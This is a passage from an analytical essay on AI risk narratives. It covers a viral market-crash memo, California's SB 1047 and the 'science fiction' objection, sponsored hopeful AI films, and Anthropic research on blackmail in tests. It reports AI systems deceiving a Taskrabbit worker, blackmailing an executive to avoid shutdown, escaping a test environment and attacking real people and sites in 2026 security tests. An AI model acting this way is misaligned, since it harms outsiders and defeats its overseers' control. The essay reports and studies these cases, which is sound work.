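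The firm also disputes the claim that nothing would slow the process. New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the remaining users have less to gain. Replacing office workers on Citrini's scale would take vastly more computing power than is used now. That demand would raise the price of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks, and companies would stop replacing them.

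Citadel Securities' main economic objection is that money saved on wages still goes to someone who can use it. In the national accounts, total output equals consumption plus investment, government spending and net exports, so if output rises while consumption falls, at least one of the other three must rise. In Citrini's own example, a company cuts its wage bill by $30 million, of which $15 million goes to AI suppliers and $15 million becomes profit. The suppliers and shareholders can spend or invest that money, and the government can tax some of it. Citadel Securities accepts that owners spend a smaller share of their income than workers do, but for demand to collapse, much of the $30 million would have to go unspent and uninvested for years.

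The accounting rule doesn't fully refute the scenario. It excludes a world in which output keeps rising while total demand collapses, but it allows a recession in which both fall, and in the memo the economy is shrinking by mid-2027. The disagreement is about how quickly new spending and investment by the people who gain from AI would make up for what the losers can no longer spend or invest.

In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman also thought the scenario made no sense. He couldn't think of a case in which technological disruption of an industry had caused a general crisis. Streaming, for example, wiped out video rental shops within a few years without causing a recession. He allowed one exception, in which the losers have so much debt that they must cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs, but he saw no evidence for it. The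 second half of the memo is about debt, though, and Krugman doesn't examine Citrini's figures on mortgages and private credit.

Some critics found partial support for Citrini in history. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes the "Engels' pause", a period during Britain's industrial revolution when output per person grew but wages stagnated. The pause shows that workers can miss out on the gains from technology for decades. But Britain's economy grew during that time, so the pause is poor evidence that low wages cause a collapse.

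Van Geelen and Shah answered their critics on the Bloomberg podcast Odd Lots. According to Spoken Goods' *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026), a summary of the episode, they gave the scenario a probability of 10–15%. They wanted to describe the bad outcome because investors are most uncomfortable when they can't picture one. They argued that S-curves based on consumer technologies may not apply, because AI agents arrive as new features in products people already use. They also thought the financial system might be unprepared even if the change took five to seven years.

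A 10–15% chance of such a crisis would be serious, but it is high for this exact chain of events, which has the same weakness as the detailed plot of *AI 2027*. The estimate makes more sense if it covers any crisis of this kind. Including the estimate in the memo would have made the warning easier to judge and probably less frightening.

On whether Citrini stood to profit from the fall, Oninvest reports that it had not bet against ServiceNow, DoorDash or American Express, and that its model portfolio held AI-related companies such as Nvidia and Alphabet.

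### After the fall

Spoken Goods notes that shares rallied after the rebuttals. Other news kept arriving all week, so the fall and the rally don't prove that Citrini frightened investors or that Citadel Securities calmed them.

Most of the scenario's disasters are set in 2027 and 2028, so they remain untested. Its early steps were partly true when it came out. Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend*, an essay that disputes the memo's logic, says that software companies already faced pressure on prices and that Indian IT companies lost about $50 billion in market value that February.

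The bond market has moved the other way. In the memo, the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds falls from 4.3% to 3.2% over the four months after October 2026, as investors prepare for weaker spending. In mid-September 2026 the actual rate was about 5.0%, close to levels last seen in 2007, according to Aptus Capital Advisors, and the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates again. To match the scenario by early 2027, the ten-year rate would have to fall by more than a third. Citadel Securities had expected spending on AI to push prices up in the near term, which fits high interest rates better than the memo's scenario does, although many other things affect rates.

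### Stories that spread like infections

In *Narrative Economics* (2019), the economist Robert Shiller, who shared the Nobel prize in 2013, argues that popular stories spread from person to person like diseases and change how much people spend and invest. His theory would explain how a memo could move a market. He borrows a model from epidemiology that divides the population into people who haven't heard the story, people who are passing it on and people who have lost interest. The story spreads as long as each teller passes it to more than one new person on average before losing interest. If each teller would pass it to two people in a population that had never heard it, the story starts to die out once half the population has heard it, because about half of the retellings then reach people who already know it.

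A story can have real effects even if it is wrong. A family that expects layoffs may put off buying a car, which lowers the car dealer's income. Shiller counts the fear that machines will take people's jobs among the stories that keep returning in new forms, and the memo is a recent version written for investors. But one Monday's fall in share prices is only a small part of what his theory predicts. It would be stronger evidence if companies cancelled investments or households saved more because of the story.

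Shiller recognises that it is also hard to distinguish a story that causes fear from one that expresses fear people already have. Hybrid Horizons says the memo did the latter, giving existing anxiety "a crisp causal structure that investors could act on". The sell-off of 12 February supports this, as does Sosnick's remark that the market had recently reacted to another essay, which compared the arrival of AI to the start of Covid. Without the memo, nervous investors would probably have found another reason to sell some of the same shares.

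Naming a fear that investors already have can still affect the market. An investor who is privately worried about card companies may hold on to them until other investors seem worried too. When everyone is reading a memo that puts ticker symbols beside the companies' names, they all learn at once what the others might sell. This could explain why American Express fell that Monday and not a month later, but it wouldn't mean the memo caused the worry.

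Krugman compares the episode to Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, broadcast on 30 October 1938. Welles presented H. G. Wells's novel about a Martian invasion partly as a series of news bulletins. According to Krugman, thousands of Americans panicked and fled their homes because the Depression and the threat of war had already put them on edge. He thinks tariffs and the risk of war with Iran had likewise put investors on edge in 2026.

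Historians doubt that the panic was nearly as large as legend has it. Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow point out that a ratings company telephoned about 5,000 households that night, and only 2% said they were listening to Welles. They argue that newspapers exaggerated the panic because radio was taking their advertising. A. Brad Schwartz, who read hundreds of letters that listeners sent afterwards, found that some people were frightened but very few fled.

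The fall in share prices, by contrast, is documented, and only its cause is in doubt. But the doubts about the 1938 panic are a reason to be careful with the memo too, since in both cases journalists had a dramatic explanation by the next day. Krugman's comparison holds up best as a point about people's state of mind. When the psychologist Hadley Cantril studied frightened listeners soon after the broadcast, some said they had thought the invaders were Germans.

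## "Science fiction" as an objection to AI safety law: California's SB 1047

In August 2024 the California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes. Some opponents dismissed those catastrophes as science fiction, much as critics had used films against the campaign to stop killer robots. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

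### What the bill would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024) covers models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 100 trillion trillion calculations. It also covers adapted versions of those models if the adaptation cost more than $10 million and took at least 30 trillion trillion calculations.

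Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, publish a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm" or help someone else cause one. The developer could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

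The bill's list of critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. It also included harm on the same scale from an AI acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. The bill covered other harms of similar severity, but not harm from information that ordinary people could easily find elsewhere.

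Only the third of these looks much like *The Terminator*, because in the first two the villain can be a person who uses AI as a tool.

### Who called it science fiction

KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* reported that prominent people in the AI industry, including many who had raised safety concerns themselves, were dismissing the worries behind the bill as science fiction. The AI researcher Kenneth Stanley used the phrase to describe how unreal it seemed that legislators were taking the idea seriously. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* quoted him as saying that it "almost seems like science fiction to see an actual bill" of this kind.

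Other opponents used milder words. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who used to work at Google, told KQED that start-ups would have to hire lawyers and auditors to guard against "purely hypothetical risks". Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, also listed academic AI researchers from Stanford, the University of Southern California and seven University of California campuses among the bill's opponents.

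"It's not science fiction at all," Wiener said in an interview for KQED's *California Blinks*, arguing that people were already trying to shut down electric grids and build chemical weapons, and that large models could make this easier. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, said that people could support it without finding "AI-terminator-wakes-up-and-kills-everyone scenarios" plausible. Both men defended the bill by pointing to the harms on its list that least resemble science fiction. This was probably good politics, but it did little to justify including the third harm, an AI that does serious damage on its own.

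In September more than a hundred Hollywood figures, including J. J. Abrams, who has directed *Star Trek* and *Star Wars* films, signed an open letter urging Newsom to approve the bill. Film-makers know no more than most people about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Their support may have made the bill easier to mock, but there is no good evidence that it affected Newsom's decision.

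### Why Newsom vetoed it

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote, "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur," and disagreed with those who thought there was no problem to solve. He didn't call the danger science fiction. His main objection was that the bill regulated models based on their size. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". Its rules would also have applied whether or not a company was using its model somewhere risky, and could have imposed strict standards on a large model's most basic functions.

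The objection about size is reasonable, since computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. But if small models are dangerous too, California needed a broader law. Newsom's reasoning therefore implies that Wiener worried too little about AI rather than too much.

Newsom also complained that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz found this hard to reconcile with the rest of the message, because Newsom said developers must adopt safety protocols and the bill's main effect would have been to require them.

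Newsom would therefore probably have vetoed the bill even without the science-fiction label. Large technology companies, members of Congress and investors were telling him that it would hurt the industry. The political scientist Thad Kousser told KQED that many people in Sacramento couldn't predict the bill's effects and may have decided that a veto was safer. The label may have helped opponents by making the milder complaint about hypothetical risks sound more obvious.

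After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for the empirical analysis he had wanted, according to a California State Senate press release. Wiener then wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. Newsom signed it in September 2025. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, but the bill sets no particular standard for them to meet. They must also report critical incidents to the state. Unlike SB 1047, the bill doesn't require them to keep the ability to shut a model down.

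Wiener kept the danger that sounds most like a film, though, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control. He dropped most of the duties, which suggests that the cost of complying with SB 1047 had been a bigger obstacle than the strangeness of the danger.

### A film is no evidence either way

In his 2007 essay "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence", Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that when he tried to discuss advanced AI, people often brought up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. He objected that writers choose a film's ending because it makes a good story, so seeing a machine uprising on screen shouldn't make anyone think one is more likely. Even people who know this may start from the film's plot and ask how far reality will differ from it, though they have no reason to start there.

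The same reasoning applies to a forecast that resembles a film. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and then notices that the scenario sounds like *The Terminator*. If screenwriters were equally likely to invent that plot whether or not the danger was real, the estimate should stay at 5%. Someone who cuts it to 1% is assuming that writers are about five times as likely to invent the plot if the danger is unreal. But Čapek wrote *R.U.R.* before anyone had built an electronic computer, and he had no way of knowing how real AI would behave.

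A forecast that matches a film in every detail is unlikely to come true, but only because it is so specific, and the exact plot of *AI 2027* is unlikely for the same reason. SB 1047 named outcomes, such as mass casualties from a cyberattack, and would have applied however they came about, so it didn't depend on a detailed plot.

Drezner offers an innocent explanation for why experts keep mentioning films anyway. Very few technologies in history have threatened everyone, so people who want a comparison often have to take one from fiction. A warning can therefore sound like a film because nothing like the danger it describes has happened before.

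A much better objection than "science fiction" is that a claim lacks data. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley, said that rules on AI risk should rest on "empirical data". Suppose a certain disaster would cost $100 billion. If it has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year, preventing it is worth up to $100 million a year. If the chance is one in a million, that falls to $100,000. Nobody in 2024 could say which probability was closer to the truth for the harms in SB 1047, so it was reasonable for a legislator to ask for evidence.

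Lack of data is a reason to collect it, though, not to assume that the lower figure is correct. SB 1047 would have made developers record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The opponents were also relying on a forecast they couldn't test, that the law would stifle AI in California. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, predicted in The Nation (2024) that the disaster "critics doomsay about" would never arrive. The bill was vetoed, so neither prediction was tested.

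### Who gains from fear

A month after the veto, Ng made a more careful case in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in his newsletter, The Batch. He argued that people who understand AI describe scenarios "based less on science than science fiction" because there are incentives to spread fear. A company, he wrote, can use fear to persuade governments to burden its competitors, especially those that give their models away. It can also tell investors that anything able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Legislators can present themselves as saviours, and some entrepreneurs can sell help with complying with the new rules.

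Ng also described how someone could become an alarmist without lying. A researcher gives a mild warning and gets attention and praise, so the next warning is a little stronger. After a few rounds, the researcher feels bound to stay consistent with earlier statements. This is the more persuasive half of the letter because it explains how people can exaggerate sincerely.

Incentives are a good reason to discount what people say about their own products, but they don't show whether a danger is real. Ng recognises this. He admits that anyone's motives are hard to guess, and says he prefers to argue about what a policy would do. Opponents of SB 1047 had incentives too. Ng runs a fund that invests in AI companies, and the firms that fought the bill were protecting their profits.

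The theory also doesn't fit the fight over SB 1047 well. If large companies were spreading fear to get governments to burden their small competitors, they should have welcomed a law that applied only to models costing more than $100 million. But Wiener told KQED that large technology companies opposed the bill, and Anthropic refused to support it without amendments. Ng would reply that small companies would have suffered indirectly, because the threat of legal action would discourage large companies from sharing their software. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the large companies objected. Incentives also don't easily explain people who gave something up to warn the public, such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely.

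### What frightening stories leave out

Amanda Gefter questioned the evidence itself in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (April 2026). She examined a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari had told on television and in the New York Times, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 couldn't solve one of the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out robots. GPT-4 then hired a person through Taskrabbit to solve it and, when that person became suspicious, claimed to have poor eyesight. Gefter calls the story wildly misleading because Harari left out how researchers had guided the model. Her first description of that guidance was wrong, and the magazine corrected it four days later.

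Her criticism applies to many reports of alarming tests. Readers of Anthropic's account of a model that resorted to blackmail, for instance, need to know what the testers told the model and what choices they left it.

Gefter also has a theoretical argument. Hinton thinks an AI with almost any goal may try to survive, because it can't finish its task if somebody switches it off. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, told Gefter that caring about survival requires something like a body, meaning a system that must constantly keep itself going or fall apart. A cell is such a system, but a language model isn't, because it will be exactly the same tomorrow whatever it says today. On this view, self-preservation can't grow out of some other goal. Di Paolo adds that a machine that cared about itself would be much less useful, since it might refuse a trip to Mars as too risky.

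Gefter concludes that there is no reason to fear that AI will develop a will to live and trick people to avoid being switched off, unless people tell it to. Her argument is strong against the fear of an AI like HAL, whose motive is survival. But an AI can do damage without caring about anything. *Half-Baked Thoughts On Whether We Should Fear AI* (2023), a blog post that also discusses the Taskrabbit test, gives the usual reply to the claim that AI is only a mimic: "agent is as agent does". The blogger isn't fully convinced, because a process that runs amok is very different from one that forms a master plan.

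Wiener didn't need to settle this question, because SB 1047's test was only whether an AI's conduct would be a crime if a person had done it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, one of the sceptics Gefter interviewed, said that systems with access to someone's bank account could have "catastrophic effects" even if they were only playing a role.

### The test of July 2026

Three months after Gefter's essay, a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave both sides evidence they could cite. AISI was measuring how well advanced models could carry out cyberattacks. According to its *Incident Report*, it gave the models access to the open internet and turned off some of their safety filters to find the limits of their abilities. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems.

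Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the institute found 19 cases in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unapproved steps against real people and organisations. In the worst of these, described by AISI (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no real-world harm. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless judged its model's behaviour severe.

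Sceptics can fairly point to the set-up. Cyber Daily reports that AISI misconfigured the tasks, leaving them with no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more extreme methods. The testers also hadn't told the models to leave outsiders alone, because they assumed the models' training made this unnecessary.

But these facts support Gefter's argument less than the Taskrabbit details did. Nobody told Mythos 5 to deceive a stranger, and the stranger was real. The model seems to have been trying to finish a task, not to survive. Hinton would expect trouble to start this way, and it requires no will to live. The test's bad design also makes it fairly realistic, since companies sometimes give AI agents impossible tasks by mistake.

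That same month, experimental OpenAI models broke out of their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store code. Wiener's definition of a safety incident had included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. The definition was speculative in 2024, but it fairly described what the OpenAI models did two years later.

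The incidents only partly address the complaint about data. They show that current models sometimes attack people without being told to. But they are poor evidence about how likely a model is to kill many people, and neither seems to have come near SB 1047's threshold of $500 million in damage. Anyone who thought in 2024 that an AI would never act this way was wrong, but such actions could still stay small.

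### Trump and the marching robots

ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, citing the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of AI agents might be "capable of taking over the entire internet".

President Trump replied two days later that AI destroying humanity was a hoax. In one post, quoted in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), he said the hoax was that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". Amodei had warned about software on the internet, but Trump dismissed a robot invasion like those in films. This is a clear example of the error about fictional evidence, because marching robots are easy to laugh at, while AI agents had already attacked Hugging Face.

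Trump's allies preferred Ng's kind of argument. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He meant to raise suspicion about their motives, but the fact that they were arguing against their own financial interest is also a reason to believe them.

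The president's tone changed within weeks, though unevenly. On 21 September he was still insisting that robots wouldn't be attacking people any time soon, according to *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (Raw Story, 2026). Eight days later, after meeting AI executives, he called for "tremendous self-regulation" (*Trump baffles with 'tremendous' claim after existential warning about AI*, Raw Story, 2026). *Trump Handlers Cut Event* (Wilkins, 2026) describes him abruptly ending a session with reporters when one began to challenge him about the word "hoax". In October he signed an order on what he now called "super intelligence", but it binds only government agencies, according to *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

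The recorded incidents probably made the label harder to use, but Trump still used it about seven weeks after AISI's test. It is also unclear how much the incidents influenced his change of tone, which followed a meeting with executives and came shortly before the midterm elections.

The effect on Congress is also hard to separate from other causes. Senators from both parties questioned OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face, but BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) links lawmakers' calls for new rules to the warning from Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic. WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026) quotes Coxon as writing that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". A few days later, RTL Today described Congress as apparently deadlocked. Trump's other main argument is that slowing down would hand the lead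 to China. That argument doesn't depend on whether the warnings sound like a film, and no record of AI misbehaviour can rebut it.

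## Paying for hopeful stories about AI

Some supporters of acceleration think decades of gloomy films have made people afraid of technology and less willing to build it, so they have started paying for hopeful films. On the safety side, the Future of Life Institute has paid for hopeful stories too. A newer argument against frightening stories is that AI models learn from text and may copy the villains in it.

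### The case against gloomy fiction

The novelist Neal Stephenson made an influential version of the case in his 2011 essay "Innovation Starvation". He had watched the early American space flights as a child and worried that the country no longer attempted anything so big. He thought science fiction could help by inspiring people to become scientists and engineers. It could also give the hundreds of specialists on a large project a shared picture of what they were building, as Isaac Asimov's robots and Robert Heinlein's rocket ships had done. But the genre had become darker and more sceptical, and Stephenson wanted writers to be ambitious again. He also blamed the lack of big projects on managers who avoid risk and drop an idea once an internet search shows that somebody has tried it before.

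In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen complained that people constantly hear that technology will ruin their lives, and that the myth of Prometheus still frightens them in the form of *Frankenstein*, *Oppenheimer* and *The Terminator*. He also argued that AI could prevent many deaths, so slowing it down will mean more people die. If he is right on both points, a film that frightens people into slowing AI down can do harm.

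Peter Diamandis founded XPRIZE, which runs competitions with large cash prizes. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers*, reports that he challenged people to name one positive film about technology. If gloomy films are someone's only image of the future, he asked, "why would you want to live there?" The invitation to Moonshots LIVE, the event he hosted for the finalists, included the stronger claim that "the future almost always arrives first as a story". Its examples were the submarine, the video call and the trip to the Moon. The submarine is a poor example, since inventors were building submarines well over two centuries before Jules Verne published *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*.

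The argument holds only if most films are gloomy, the gloom makes people afraid, and their fear slows technology down. Diamandis exaggerates the gloom. In *The Martian* (2015), a worldwide hit, engineering saves a stranded astronaut. Diamandis has a stronger case with films about AI. But there is little evidence that those films cause much fear, since surveys have found no overall link between watching science fiction and opposing AI.

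Fear can slow a technology, as it did with nuclear power, but it is unclear how much fiction contributed even in that case. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, opened twelve days before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. American utilities had already been cancelling reactors for years because of rising costs and weak demand. Fear has sometimes sped up AI, since OpenAI's founders gave it as one of their reasons for starting the company.

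The argument also assumes that hopeful stories inspire engineers better than gloomy ones. Stephenson's own novel *Snow Crash* (1992) is a counterexample, because engineers can evidently borrow a technology from a story without wanting to live in its world. The novel takes place in a wrecked America where private companies have taken over most of the government's work. Technology companies nevertheless spent billions of dollars trying to build its virtual world, the Metaverse, and Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021.

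### Google's films and the XPRIZE

Google began paying for films before the XPRIZE existed. In *Google Is Getting Into the Movie Business to Produce Pro-Tech Propaganda*, Newcombe describes two Google projects with Range Media Partners, a talent and production company. Through AI on Screen, which began in April 2025, the partners planned to commission short films about people and AI over eighteen months, and hoped to turn two into features. 100 Zeros looks for films and television programmes that Google can help fund or produce. It had already put some marketing money into *Cuckoo*, a 2024 horror film.

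Diamandis announced the $3.5 million Future Vision XPRIZE in March 2026, with backing from Google and Range. Entrants had until 15 August to submit a trailer or short film of up to three minutes showing a positive future. Google accepted live action, animation and work made with AI, and suggested its own AI video tool, Flow. Diamandis told Fortune that he didn't want an AI to write the script and make the film "without a human in the loop".

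More than 2,500 entries arrived. The winner, announced in September, was *The Gifted*, an AI-made trailer by an independent film-maker known as Jeff Synthesized. It met Diamandis's rule as worded because a person was in charge, though readers of the March announcement might have expected something else. According to *AI-Made Sci-Fi Project The Gifted Wins $2.5M Future Vision XPRIZE* (Mega, 2026), the prize was $100,000 to develop the screenplay and a $2.5 million equity investment in the feature. Moonshots had advertised the larger sum as a grant, but an equity investor normally owns part of the film. Four runners-up received $100,000 each, and *The Gifted* won another $50,000 in a public vote.

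In *The Gifted*, an eleven-year-old boy tries to rebuild his dead mother from her texts, voice and diary. Something then emerges across the town's computer networks and quietly cares for everyone, according to *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026), a summary of Google's announcement. The sponsors asked for hope, but the winning story still depends on something going out of control. A horror film could use the same premise. An AI that spreads through a town's networks without permission is close to what Dario Amodei warned about that same month, and a 2013 episode of *Black Mirror* had already told a sad story about a woman who recreates her dead partner from his messages.

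### Hopeful stories from the safety side

The Future of Life Institute, which made the frightening *Slaughterbots*, has also run contests for hopeful stories. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures program, says every early article about the institute's work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it".

Teams in the institute's Worldbuilding Competition had to imagine a hopeful 2045 in which AGI had existed for at least five years. In one world, a central AI distributes goods fairly, and in another, people belong to digital nations without borders. The institute also supported the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest, run with Hollywood, Health & Society, for television scripts about fair uses of AI. The first contest opened in 2022, and the winning script is about a murder that unsettles a town where AI serves everyone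 equally.

Javorsky argues that people can't prevent risks they can't imagine or steer towards a good future they haven't imagined. This claim is more modest than Diamandis's because it doesn't depend on films having frightened the public. It also fits the Budapest students' difficulty in imagining good futures with AI. A contest could help if entrants have to explain how their world came about. A three-minute trailer can show a happy town without explaining who controls the AI, what it costs or why nobody misuses it. *AI 2027* had trouble with these same questions in its attempt at a good ending.

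### Is it propaganda?

Newcombe has some evidence for her charge that Google has an image problem and is paying film-makers to fix it. She says Google wants to improve young people's opinion of its products, and Business Insider reported that the company hoped film-makers would adopt its technology. Mira Lane, a Google vice-president, has described part of her work as helping the company "combat a deluge of dystopian narratives". Lane also judged the XPRIZE, alongside an executive from Salesforce, another sponsor. The other judges included Stephenson and Rod Roddenberry, whose father created *Star Trek*.

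Lane has said publicly that AI has moved from science fiction into everyday life, and that films can explore "the ways we want to coexist with this technology". Diamandis says audiences already get plenty of pessimistic stories. Both are reasonable defences of making hopeful films, but neither addresses the sponsor's interest in the result. A film-maker who thinks Google's AI is dangerous can make a film about that elsewhere, but couldn't expect it to win a contest for positive visions of the future.

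The same is true of *Slaughterbots*, which was made by an organisation to win support for a treaty it wants. Paying for a story with a message isn't dishonest in itself, and audiences can allow for the sponsor's motives if they know who the sponsor is. Google's part in *Cuckoo* is a little troubling because, although the 100 Zeros logo appeared in the opening credits, few viewers would have connected the name with Google, which didn't seek publicity for its contribution. Google probably had little to hide in that case, since a horror film with no obvious message about AI makes poor propaganda.

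### The villains of autumn 2026

The hopeful films face strong competition. *Tech CEOs* (Siegler, 2026) lists four films about technology's leaders due out at around the same time. *Artificial* is about the turmoil at OpenAI. In *The Social Reckoning*, which he also directed, Aaron Sorkin writes about Facebook again, sixteen years after *The Social Network*. *Musk* is a documentary about Elon Musk, and *You Can See Everything* is about Elizabeth Holmes, who went to prison for defrauding investors in her blood-testing company. *How ‘You Can See Everything’ Exacts Hollywood’s Revenge on Big Tech* (Zeitchik, 2026) describes the films as storytellers getting back at engineers. *Hollywood turns on big tech* (Sottile, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told CNBC *Artificial* looked like "an awful movie", though he said he supported people's creativity.

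The villains in these films are people, which is a problem for the XPRIZE. Diamandis wanted to counter *The Terminator*, and a film about a kind machine might do that, but it doesn't counter a film about whether the head of an AI company can be trusted. *The Gifted* is also only a trailer so far, while *Artificial* opens at Christmas.

In the TIME article *How Movies About Tech Turned Dystopian*, Chow (2026) suggests that the new films could harm the industry's plans for AI or "backfire spectacularly against Hollywood itself". Nobody knows yet which is more likely. The films can't explain the alarm in the September 2026 polls, because *You Can See Everything* reached cinemas only in late October. Public alarm may have influenced the films instead, since studios like subjects that people are already angry about.

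Nobody seems to have measured whether any of the hopeful projects has changed an audience's views either. The XPRIZE's public vote shows which trailer voters liked best, but someone can enjoy a film about a loving machine and still want strict laws on AI. A proper test would cost little compared with the prize. The sponsors could show the five finalists' trailers to some randomly chosen people and unrelated trailers to others, then ask both groups for their views on AI a month later.

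### How a story could teach a machine

Stories might also affect AI through the people who use it. According to Scientific American, researchers at the MIT Media Lab found that users who expect a chatbot to be manipulative can start a hostile feedback loop, in which they treat it with suspicion and it responds similarly.

Training offers a more direct route. The developer of a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first shows it an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the internet, and adjusts it to better predict what comes next. During this stage, called pretraining, the model learns grammar and facts, as well as what tends to happen in a given situation. In a second stage, called post-training, the developer teaches it to act as a helpful assistant.

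Suppose the model is managing a company's email and reads that an executive is about to shut the model down. If post-training never covered anything similar, the model may fall back on how such scenes usually continue in the text it has read, with the AI fighting back as HAL 9000 and Skynet do.

Anthropic tested a scene like this in 2025. Claude Opus 4 learned from the emails that the executive was having an affair and threatened to expose him in up to 96% of runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) gives the same rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. The company and the executive were invented, and the testers had deliberately given the models a motive and the means, so these figures don't show how often AI blackmails people in ordinary use. Anthropic had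 seen no case of it outside tests.

In May 2026, Anthropic said it believed the original source of Claude's blackmail attempts was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Leistner, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*).

### What Anthropic measured and what it inferred

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a more careful technical account. The researchers considered whether post-training was accidentally rewarding this kind of behaviour. When they ran a smaller version of post-training on a smaller model, bad behaviour fell slightly, which suggests that post-training had failed to remove the problem rather than created it. In a related test about sabotaging research, the model also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so it seemed to be less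 well behaved when playing another AI.

These results are fairly good evidence that the behaviour came from pretraining, but they don't show that it came from science fiction. Pretraining text also includes crime novels, news about real blackmailers and research papers about AI that resists being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction, but they didn't retrain Claude without it.

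The models' own explanations fit more than one cause. In a typical example, a model with the goal of serving American interests reasoned that it couldn't do so once it was shut down, so it had to prevent the shutdown. Geoffrey Hinton expects this reasoning from an AI with almost any goal. The model could have learned it from stories about computers threatened with shutdown, or from the many ordinary texts in which people remove an obstacle to get what they want.

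Kutasov and colleagues then tried using better stories to fix the problem. They had a model write obviously fictional tales about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave. Training on these stories reduced bad behaviour in the tests, even though none was specifically about blackmail. A larger mixture of hopeful stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, the researchers added about 12,000 stories in which the characters handle difficult situations calmly and explain their decisions. Blackmail and similar behaviour fell further, to between a third and three-quarters of the previous rate.

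The success of the good stories doesn't show that bad stories caused the problem. The good stories might work by replacing what the model learned from bad ones, or by giving it an example to follow where it had none. The researchers don't know whether the stories needed to show calm, healthy characters or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

The researchers also tried a more efficient remedy than fiction, and explaining the reasons for good behaviour seems to have mattered more than having a plot. Training on examples of an AI refusing to misbehave, in scenarios much like the tests, lowered the average rate of bad behaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more such examples it fell to about 1%. The researchers got the same result from a far smaller set of conversations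 in which the AI gives thoughtful advice to a person with an ethical dilemma.

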